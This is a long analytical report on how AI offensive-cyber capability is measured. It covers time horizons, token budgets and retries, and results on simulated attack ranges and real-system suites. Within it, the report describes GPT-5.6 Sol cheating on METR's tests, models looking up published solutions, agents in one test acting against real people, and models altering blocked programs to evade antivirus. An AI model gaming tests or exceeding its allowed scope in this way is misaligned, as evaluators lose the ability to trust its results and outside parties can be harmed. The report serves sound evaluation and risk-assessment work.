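It is not entirely clear whose hour this is, because the text refers to the median participant but the plot's caption refers to the top 1% of human teams. When Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon with larger and smaller groups of top teams, it kept the same order of magnitude. The choice of experts could therefore change the result by a factor of two or three, but it probably doesn't explain all of the tenfold difference from Peters. Following Lyptus's recent trend back from 3.1 hours to the spring of 2025 also gives a little under an hour, so the six-minute figure looks like the outlier.

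Besides the clock, the AI setups also differed. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 15 or 25 tool calls (actions such as running a command). The winning AI entry in the contest used software that its developers had spent about 500 hours building. Palisade's own three agents solved only five, three and two challenges. About two thirds of the challenges required working with outside machines, which the agents' software was not designed to do. If Palisade had tested only its own agents, it would have reported a much shorter horizon for AI in general.

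### Tokens, tools and second tries

Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, slightly less than AISI's cap of 2.5 million. When it raised the limit to ten million for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On Lyptus's recent trend, a gain that large would otherwise take ten months of model progress.

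The 10.5-hour figure is less reliable than the 3.1-hour one. Like AISI's 14-hour estimate, it is longer than any human time listed for its suite. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also notes that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. A second attempt at those tasks would raise the model's score even if the extra tokens were useless.

The size of this effect depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose that, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5.3-Codex always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third and has an even chance on the rest, much as METR found for GPT-5. A second try at the failures would then raise its success rate from 50% to 58%. With METR's formula and a typical steepness (b between 0.8 and 1), this would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Lyptus measured a factor of 3.4, so the larger budget probably accounts for most of the increase. AISI's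 comparison of budgets, which involved no extra tries, supports this. At the rate it found, five times the tokens would make the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

Why does the horizon react so strongly? In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^b. If some improvement multiplies the odds by r at every length, the new horizon is

h × r^(1/b)

Going from 50% to 55% success multiplies the odds of success by 1.22. If the odds rise by that factor on every task, the horizon lengthens more when the curve is flatter. It grows by 22% when the slope b is 1 and by 41% when b is 0.58, the value that fits Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite.

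A better scaffold can lengthen a model's measured time horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematics problems that people solve by writing programs. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 0.56 hours on its own and 1.44 hours inside an agent scaffold. For Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, the scaffold raised the horizon more than fivefold, from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. On InterCode-CTF, one of the cyber benchmarks in the Lyptus suite, the reported success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o was at most 40%. Petrov and Volkov recount that another team raised it to 92% after five weeks' work on how the model was used.

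### When the model breaks the rules

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as solving a task. Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their network access. METR faced a much harder case in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software suite. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

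METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

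Each of the three rules biases the estimate. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success assumes that the trick would also work outside the test, where there may be no scoring program to fool. Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Cheating is even harder to define in a cyber suite, because finding a way in that the designers overlooked is part of the skill.

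Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had never cheated, METR's suite could not have confirmed a horizon of 71 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, which is why METR warns about estimates above that length. A model that can solve 55% of such tasks has a 5% chance of solving all five (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on them is compatible with a horizon not far above 16 hours or one of several hundred hours.

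Lyptus's suite has a lower ceiling, and models are approaching it. Lyptus added two benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, to get more realistic long tasks. By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 80% on CVE-Bench, twice GPT-5's score in August. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst says it considers the benchmark's first level saturated. Lyptus's published results end with models from early 2026, and it would need longer tasks to measure much stronger ones.

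### Why the growth is firmer than the length

If an error shortens all the human times by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. This helps explain how Peters could report a horizon of only six minutes and still find a doubling time of about five months, close to Lyptus's 5.7 months.

But the match is partly luck. Peters's five-month figure covers models since 2019, and Lyptus found 9.8 months for that period. The two studies differ widely on the oldest models. Peters's trend line, extended back to GPT-2, implies a horizon of a few hundredths of a second at most, far below his shortest task. Lyptus estimates 30 seconds for GPT-2, and METR estimated two seconds using its software suite. Only three of the 15 models in the Lyptus study date from before 2024, so its longer trend depends heavily on a few results that are very hard to estimate precisely. The trend since 2024 doesn't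 depend on them and deserves more trust.

Token budgets and cheating rules affect the trend. A low budget makes progress look slower, as AISI's cap did. The Decoder reports that Lyptus's researchers took the ten-million-token result as a sign that they were underestimating the pace of progress. A strict rule on cheating may also make progress look slower, since the model with the highest cheating rate in METR's tests was one of the newest.

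Public benchmarks can have the opposite effect. Peters thought it nearly certain that developers had trained models on many of the tasks in his study, and newer models have had more chances to train on published solutions. But horizons grew faster on AISI's private suite, where they should have grown more slowly if leaked solutions explained most of the growth. The two trends aren't strictly comparable, since AISI used 80% horizons and started in late 2024, but they give no reason to think that leaked solutions explain the trend.

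METR's comparison across domains found rapid growth in other fields too. On Project Euler, the best model's horizon rose from 0.09 to 4.28 hours in less than a year, with a fitted doubling time of roughly 75 days. Clark also describes an MIT study in which workers judged AI results on about 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that the best models completed with a 50% success rate rose from three or four hours to a week. If a week means 40 working hours, the doubling time was a little over four months.

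These doubling times range from about two and a half to six months, which is wide for a forecast, but all of them mean at least a fourfold increase in a year. The horizons themselves differ much more. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 3.2 hours in the Lyptus study, 3.4 hours on Project Euler (with an interval from 1.8 to 9.3) and about 11 hours on METR's software suite. In the MIT study, the best models already had a horizon of a week several months before Opus 4.6 existed. The MIT curve is also extremely flat, since the models that completed week-long tasks half the time reached a 70% success rate only on tasks of about an hour. A statement that models can now do three hours of hacking is therefore incomplete without the tasks, the success rate, the way human time was measured and the budget.

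A model with a short time horizon can still help carry out a long operation if the operation consists of many short tasks and people step in where the model fails. Lyptus's tasks are separate pieces of offensive work with answers that a program can check, so the horizon doesn't limit the operations in which a model can take part. In November 2025, a few months after Peters's six-minute estimate, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Peters recounts that Anthropic estimated the AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. He thought the case fitted his picture of models that were brittle and worked over short stretches, but were improving. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the group used the model to break complex attacks into smaller parts.

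## Two simulated network attacks: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people still did part of the tactical work. A cyber range tests whether a model can do all of that work itself. The model has to choose where to start, keep track of what it has learned about each machine, notice when an approach has failed and try another. It also has to work out which skill the next step needs. A capture-the-flag task largely reveals this, because a task that consists of one program or website has few places where the weakness could be.

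Memory is also a bigger problem on a range. In an attempt of up to 100 million tokens, the model has to rely on summaries of its earlier work, and a summary may omit a detail about one machine that the model needs many steps later. McFadyen and colleagues, who analysed attempts on one of AISI's ranges, add that the evaluators told the models only whether they had finished the whole attack, not whether they were on the right track.

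### The range of nine flags

AISI's Trends Report includes results from an early range, a network built to resemble a possible target. AISI placed nine flags along a multi-step attack on this network, and the report covers the first three. Models were increasingly able to reach the first flag, which was the easiest, but they rarely reached the second or third. At the time, the best models solved half of AISI's apprentice-level narrow tasks.

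AISI tested each flag in isolation, so the models' low scores on the second and third flags cannot be due to errors adding up over a long attack. The models must have found those parts of the attack hard in themselves. Each flag required a sequence of actions, and AISI gave each its own difficulty level, so the second and third may also have been harder than an apprentice-level task. The experiment shows that the models of 2025 had trouble with fairly short parts of an attack, but it could not measure how much worse they would do if they had to carry out the parts in a row.

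### Two complete attacks

AISI's later ranges do measure this. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours, an average of 37 minutes per step. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, which includes AISI's findings on that model, the ranges use weaknesses common in real companies, such as out-of-date software, wrong settings and reused passwords.

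The model starts with access to the network, and the exercise ends once the model controls it, so the range doesn't test whether the model can break in from outside or turn its control into money or damage. AISI also included no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms on a real network.

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Some sections of the range involve only ordinary information technology (IT).

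AISI reported results for both ranges in April and May 2026. It tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint (April) | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | Never |
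| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Published counts of how often GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones differ. OpenAI reported in April that the model had finished it in one of ten attempts when AISI tested it before release. The Decoder reported two of ten, and AISI's own post in May reported three of ten. Three is the best figure to use because it is AISI's own and the most recent, although AISI does not explain why the number rose. The difference matters little, because a model with a long-run success rate of 20% would finish one, two or three of ten attempts about 77% of the time.

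The same caution applies to the improvement in Mythos Preview. The older checkpoint completed three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate. The newer one completed six of ten, for an interval of 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, since no model had completed that range before. AISI points out that its estimate of what the best models can do can change noticeably with a later version of the same model.

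The first checkpoint got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower, and AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the whole range. That is better evidence about the risk to power stations and factories, though it comes from three successful attempts on one simulated plant, which was designed to have a route through it.

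AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps in July, which supports this prediction.

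### Narrow scores and long attacks

AISI does not calculate time horizons from its ranges because it has only two. But its narrow tasks can be used to roughly predict performance on The Last Ones. The best models have an 80% horizon of about 14 hours on these tasks at 50 million tokens. With the usual range of slopes, METR's formula predicts that they would succeed on a 20-hour task about 75% of the time.

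The newer Mythos checkpoint finished six of ten attempts, which is compatible with that prediction. GPT-5.5 finished only three of ten, which is too few to fit the prediction if the 14-hour horizon applies to it too. A model with a 75% success rate would finish three or fewer of ten attempts less than 1% of the time. This suggests that narrow tasks overstate what GPT-5.5 can do in a long attack, but the comparison depends on a single range, an estimate of how long that range takes a human, and an extrapolated horizon.

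GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern on Irregular's larger set of long tasks. In tests that OpenAI published in April 2026, the model succeeded in 98% of its attempts at isolated network-attack challenges, but averaged only 26% on a second suite of 11 long scenarios. It solved seven of the 11 at least once, so its average on those seven was about 41%. GPT-5.4 had solved five, with an average of about 20% on those. GPT-5.5 was therefore about twice as reliable on the scenarios it could solve, but it still failed most of the time.

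### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain of ten steps at 80% each succeeds about 11% of the time, and the same calculation applies to the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Suppose a model completes each of them with probability p, the steps are independent, and the first failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is

P(finish) = p^32

The model completes step k only if it has also completed every step before it, which has probability p^k. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of steps it completes:

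average steps = p + p² + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

| Success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18.3 |
| 97.6% | 46% | 22.0 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 98.4% | 60% | 24.9 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

When per-step reliability is already high, small changes in it have large effects on the whole chain. A model that improves from 95% to 98% per step gains only three percentage points on a narrow task of that difficulty, which an evaluator with a few dozen attempts might not notice. Its chance of finishing the whole chain rises from 19% to 52%. A jump from no completions to several in ten attempts therefore does not require a new kind of ability.

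The first Mythos checkpoint finished three of its ten attempts, which corresponds to a 96.3% success rate per step. At that rate it should have completed about 18 steps per attempt on average, but it completed 22. The difference comes from the failed attempts. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven averaged nearly 18 steps each, compared with only 12 in the simple model.

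Chance could explain this. An AI with a 97.6% chance of completing each step would complete 22 steps on average and have a 46% chance of finishing. It would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, so ten attempts are too few to reject the simple model. But there is reason to doubt that model, because the steps are unlikely to be equally hard and an AI on The Last Ones can usually try again after a mistake.

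### Bottlenecks, retries and partial credit

Suppose instead that one step is much harder than the rest. If a model completes the twentieth step 35% of the time and every other step 99.5% of the time, it finishes the range 30% of the time and completes 22 steps on average, as the first Mythos checkpoint did. These per-step success rates are invented, and others would fit too, but they show that one hard step in the second half of the attack is enough to produce AISI's results.

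Three models of different strength failed, on average, within a few steps of each other, which gives some indirect support for such an obstacle. The seven failed Mythos attempts averaged nearly 18 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 without ever finishing, and Kimi K3's nine failed attempts in July averaged about 15. However, attempts that stopped at widely different steps could also produce similar averages.

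McFadyen and colleagues measured whether models were still making progress on The Last Ones as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving early, at a low score, and the newer Mythos checkpoint had stopped at a high score, short of full completion. The researchers counted a model as having stopped if its gain near the limit was less than one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. One extra step in one of ten attempts, anywhere in the second half of the budget, would have exceeded that threshold. The Mythos attempts that had not finished by 50 million tokens were apparently stuck, and more tokens alone would probably not have helped.

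In the invented example, a person who completed the twentieth step for the model would raise its chance of finishing from 30% to 86%. If all 32 steps were equally hard, help with any one of them would add only about one percentage point. A model's failure on a range where it works alone may therefore be weak evidence of what a group could do with the same model and an expert's help. A small improvement in the right skill could also make the next model far more successful.

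Retries have an even larger effect. A model that succeeds in two tries out of three, and can make up to three tries at each step, completes a step with probability

1 − (1/3)³ = 26/27 ≈ 96.3%

That again gives it a 30% chance of finishing all 32 steps. With only one try per step, its chance would be about one in 430,000. Most of the success in this example comes from retrying after failures that have no consequences, as on The Last Ones. If every failed try had a 10% chance of alerting a defender who could end the attack, its chance of finishing would fall from 30% to about 9%.

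An attacker may also be able to restart the whole operation. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts would finish at least one of three independent attempts 66% of the time. Whether three attempts are possible depends on the target, because a company that discovers the first intrusion will probably change something before the second.

On isolated tasks, too, GPT-5.5 did worst at staying unnoticed. OpenAI reported that it succeeded in 54% of Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 98% of its network-attack challenges. Irregular also saw weak operational security, or difficulty avoiding exposure during an attack, as a limit on what the model could achieve in practice. Still, GPT-5.5 passed 93% of OpenAI's own simulated network scenarios. A few of these have defences, and it passed one that temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many alarms at once, so weak evasion was not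 a complete barrier.

Partial credit makes it possible to compare models that never finish. Without it, Opus 4.6 and every weaker model would have scored zero on The Last Ones. But the number of steps depends on how the designers divided the work. Three completions in ten on Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, correspond to a success rate of 84% per step, compared with 96.3% on The Last Ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that Cooling Tower is harder, because its designers may have divided the attack into larger steps.

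An attack's value to the attacker also isn't proportional to the number of steps completed. An extortionist who wants a few confidential documents might find them on the first machines and not need the rest of the network. For an attacker who needs control of the whole network at once, an attempt that stops halfway, at step 16, is a failure, and it may have warned the victim.

### AgentCyberRange, an outside comparison

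AISI has not released The Last Ones, so outside researchers cannot rerun it. In June 2026 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published an open alternative. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 are on an attack path, between three and six in each network. The other 113 are decoys, which a model has to rule out without spending too much time on them.

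The model starts with only the address of an entry point and has to break into the first machine itself. Some machines restart from time to time, so a model can lose access it has gained. Some run antivirus software, and in selected networks a simulated defender watches for suspicious behaviour and reacts to it. A program scores each attempt by checking whether the model has left a marker on each target machine. A model has at most 500 steps and two hours per network. These steps are the model's actions, whereas the 32 steps of The Last Ones are stages of the attack.

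GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with an average of 31.7% over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, not counting 12 attempts that ended because it refused to continue. The four Chinese models scored between 5.7% and 13.0%. Liu and colleagues found that the top models took over nearly all of some networks but never got beyond the entry point in others. A test with only one network could have made the same models look very capable or barely capable, which is a reason to be careful with results from The Last Ones.

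GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but struggled with these networks, possibly because it had to find its own way in, most machines were decoys, and some networks had defences. The time limit probably also held some models back. GLM-5.1 used an average of 111 of its 120 minutes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger budgets might raise the scores. The 31.7% therefore measures attacks under time pressure, and AISI's 100-million-token attempts are a better guide to what a patient attacker could do.

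The researchers also ran the test with hints to find out what the models were missing. A map of the network helped several models very little. A list of the actual weaknesses helped more, but the best score was still only 46.3%, which suggests that finding the weaknesses was not the main difficulty. Much of the remaining difficulty was in connecting one success to the next, which narrow tasks leave out.

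In a second part of the benchmark, with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, the search itself was the larger problem. GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% without hints and 33.0% with the most detailed ones, and most models gained the most from learning which pages had flaws. GPT-5.5 found flaws less often the deeper they lay in an application, from 35% of those two interactions away from the starting page to 11% of those six away. As in the first part, models did worse when they had to explore further.

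Liu and colleagues examined failed attempts on the networks and found that models wasted effort on machines with no usable weakness and stopped too early after a success. On one task that no model solved, models took control of a machine but did not search it thoroughly for the information that would have led them to the next one. PentestGPT-V2, a system built specifically for security testing, also failed this task. OpenAI reported a similar weakness when GPT-5.5 spent days looking for flaws in widely used real software. The model found promising leads but judged poorly which ones deserved more work, and it never produced a complete working attack.

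Results also varied from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5 took over 43.9% of the targets in at least one of its three attempts, compared with an average of 31.7% per attempt. In one network, it failed to break into a machine with a standard tool but succeeded in another attempt by writing its own. An evaluator who tests each model once could easily miss an ability that an attacker would find by trying repeatedly.

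Antivirus software did not reliably stop the models, which sometimes changed a blocked program until it got through. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, decoy services meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs that a real security team could have used to trace them. Liu and colleagues' overall score combines results from networks with and without such defences, so it does not show how much the defences lowered the models' scores.

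## Tests with no planted path: Zero Energy and FrontierCyber

The Last Ones and AgentCyberRange both have a planted path, a route to the goal that their designers built in. Real companies try to close every route an attacker could take, although they often overlook some. Two tests from 2026, Zero Energy and FrontierCyber, imitate this situation by leaving out the planted path. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, and FrontierCyber is a suite of real systems from the security firm Irregular.

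### What a planted path gives away

When designers plant a path, persistence always makes sense because a route exists. A real attacker may spend weeks on a target that has no opening. Designers also plant weaknesses they already know about, often ones with published descriptions that the model may have read in training. Because they want the exercise to be solvable, they have a reason to leave each clue where a competent attacker would look.

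Evaluators lose a lot when a test has no planted path. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), a brochure from the American company that helped AISI build Zero Energy, lists "known completion paths" among the selling points of its ranges. With a known path, designers can count the steps, estimate how long a person would need, and interpret the result. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduced the suite of that name in June 2026, points out that a planted weakness has a known difficulty, so it bounds a model's capability from above and below.

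Without a planted path, evaluators don't know the difficulty in advance, and a failure has two possible explanations. The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(a usable route exists) × P(the model completes it, if it exists)

When testers plant a path, every target has an opening, so the success rate measures the model alone. Without a planted path, a 20% success rate could come from a weak model that finds an opening in only a fifth of its targets, though all of them have one, or from a model that never misses an opening, though only a fifth of its targets have one. Successes are also harder to interpret, because a mistake in setting up the test may have left an easy way in.

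Some practitioners thought existing tests were too easy to be much use for judging real attacks. In July 2026 David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). His company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in this view because Armadin sells AI attack testing, but models have also saturated AISI's longest narrow tasks, which supports his view.

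### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the security architecture. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious behaviour on the computers.

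A model starts with a connection to the network but no login. It has to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by submitting a stored credential for the administrator account. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints. It also kept internet access off, after disclosing that agents in one of its earlier cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). All three models it tested come from OpenAI.

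| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes of model running time and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

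Twelve successes in twelve attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network. But this is only one network, and the AgentCyberRange results varied too much between networks for success on one to be good evidence of success on another.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and that progress still exceeded them. The range went from unsolvable to saturated in a single model generation. It can still distinguish the two Astra models by speed and cost, but no longer by success rate.

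The Astra results also help explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. If Sol had been the only model tested, its failures could have meant that the network had no usable route. Astra's later successes rule that out, so under these conditions Sol lacked an ability that the Astra models have. Generally, when a test has no planted path, a failure is ambiguous until another model or person succeeds.

According to AISI's technical report, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. Some of the difference may come from the test, because following a planted path requires less research.

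GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which would have ended such a run about 3% of the way through.

### How the test differed from a real attack

A misconfigured router helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. They still had no login, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI acknowledged they had begun from "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore concerns what the models can do inside a network and gives no evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The next version of the range will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

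The mistake also shows how hard it is to judge a range without a planted path. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, relying on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. That suggests the range was hard, but a design review can miss errors in the network as built. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and noticing such errors is part of an attacker's skill. Still, AISI meant to test the models against the network it had designed, and the network they attacked was easier to enter.

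The absence of human defenders probably matters more. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched the network and no person or AI system responded to intrusions. AISI said in April that it wanted to simulate hardened networks with both kinds of defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy has only the automated kind. A model that does research by experiment will make many failed attempts, and an alert defender could notice any of them.

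The running times give a rough idea of how much a security team could change the results. Suppose a team has a 5% chance in any hour of spotting the intruder and shutting it out. An attack of t hours then goes undisturbed with probability 0.95^t, which is 11% for GPT-6 Astra's median run, 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's, and 76% for the fastest run. The 5% is invented, and a faster model may be easier to notice in any given hour because it does more in that time. But if its speed makes it only slightly easier to notice, the newer model's advantage against a defended network would be much larger than it appears from the two perfect scores.

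AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests, such as writing working attacks on known flaws. An attacker would have to get around the refusals and OpenAI's monitoring, or wait for an equally capable model without these safeguards.

AISI also had to turn off some of the network's own protections, a group of Windows security features that did not work well on the simulated machines. One of them guards login secrets, which could matter because the test's goal was a login secret, although the runs can't show how much. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many real networks are at least that far behind on updates.

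The goal was narrow, too. As on The Last Ones, the exercise ended with control of the systems, before any theft or damage.

The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. These differences could have made the attack easier or harder. Cloud security tools might have detected the models, but cloud services would also have given them more to attack. Real users can be tricked, and forgotten systems are often the easiest way in. The models had no internet access or human help. AISI treats the results as a minimum because it thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve them.

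### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

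Haigh considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. The argument is that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, so a model that defeats it should also defeat weaker ones. This is convincing for a company with poor defences and nobody watching them, if the attacker already has a foothold. It is less convincing for other companies, because better router settings or an attentive security team could make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

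According to Diario TI, Haigh expected such attacks to be detectable but added that this helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit between 6 p.m. and 9:30 the next morning, so a company that reads its overnight alarms at 10 would learn of the attack after it had succeeded.

Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach comparable cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI's work suggested that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. AISI itself gave a lag of four to seven months, which would put such a model between January and April 2027, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. However, that estimate predates the large gains of April 2026. Attackers using such a model would not face OpenAI's safeguards, which are one of the main barriers between the Zero Energy result and a real attack.

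The NCSC therefore advised organisations to review any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, install security updates within hours instead of days, and monitor continuously. Haigh acknowledged that the advice was not new but said it had become more urgent.

### FrontierCyber

Zero Energy is a simulated company, even if its controls are realistic. FrontierCyber uses real systems, including phones, routers, databases and hosted software services. Irregular plants no weaknesses in them and gives no hints about where to look. It also leaves their normal defences in place where possible.

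Each FrontierCyber challenge has three parts. The environment is the system under attack, the objective is a security outcome such as reading a protected file, and the configuration sets the model's starting access, tools and budget. Every model starts from the same position but may take any route. Scoring is as clear as in a capture-the-flag task, because a hidden piece of text becomes visible only when the model reaches the objective. Most challenges require the model to find a new weakness. Others use old software versions with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they test a different skill.

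Irregular can't know how hard a challenge is, so it predicts the difficulty before any model tries it. It considers how closely others have examined the software, how often they have found flaws in it, what access the model starts with, how strong the defences are and how many steps an attack is likely to need. For a phone or another device, Irregular scores the most similar software and adjusts the score. It sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) and, once models have tried them, compares its predictions with the results.

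The suite also credits partial progress, which makes failures less ambiguous. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone whose browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are present. If a model attacking through the browser mentions that name, it has very probably got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective. A model that gets this far has shown more ability than one that finds nothing, although both failed. Experts review the cases that a program can't decide, and Irregular uses an AI grader, calibrated against those experts, to help with the transcripts.

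When a model finds an unknown flaw in real software, that is evidence of discovery, but once the flaw is public, a later model can look it up or remember it. A software update can also close a route that an earlier model used. Irregular therefore fixes each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the systems, objectives and scoring rules, and compares two models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, a model tested in September may beat one tested in June only because the snapshot has become easier.

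This protects comparisons between models but makes it hard to measure a trend. METR can place models from 2019 and 2026 on one trend line because its tasks stay the same. To extend a trend with FrontierCyber, Irregular would have to rerun old models alongside new ones each time, and developers may have withdrawn some of the old models.

### Two models on three suites

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three suites. The first has 22 short tasks called Atomic Challenges. Irregular keeps the design of these tasks private and avoids overlap with public challenges, as its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains.

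The second suite, CyScenarioBench, has ten long scenarios. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company studies real incidents, turns the attackers' decisions into diagrams of possible routes, and builds new simulated networks around them. The designers therefore know the routes in advance, unlike on FrontierCyber, the third suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

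| Suite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, or 38%, and Sol solved 34, or 15%. The suites in the table measure different things, so their scores don't show that a model loses some 60 percentage points between short tasks and real systems. The 38% depends on how many easy and hard challenges Irregular chose to include. Some challenges may also have no solution, whereas every short task presumably has one.

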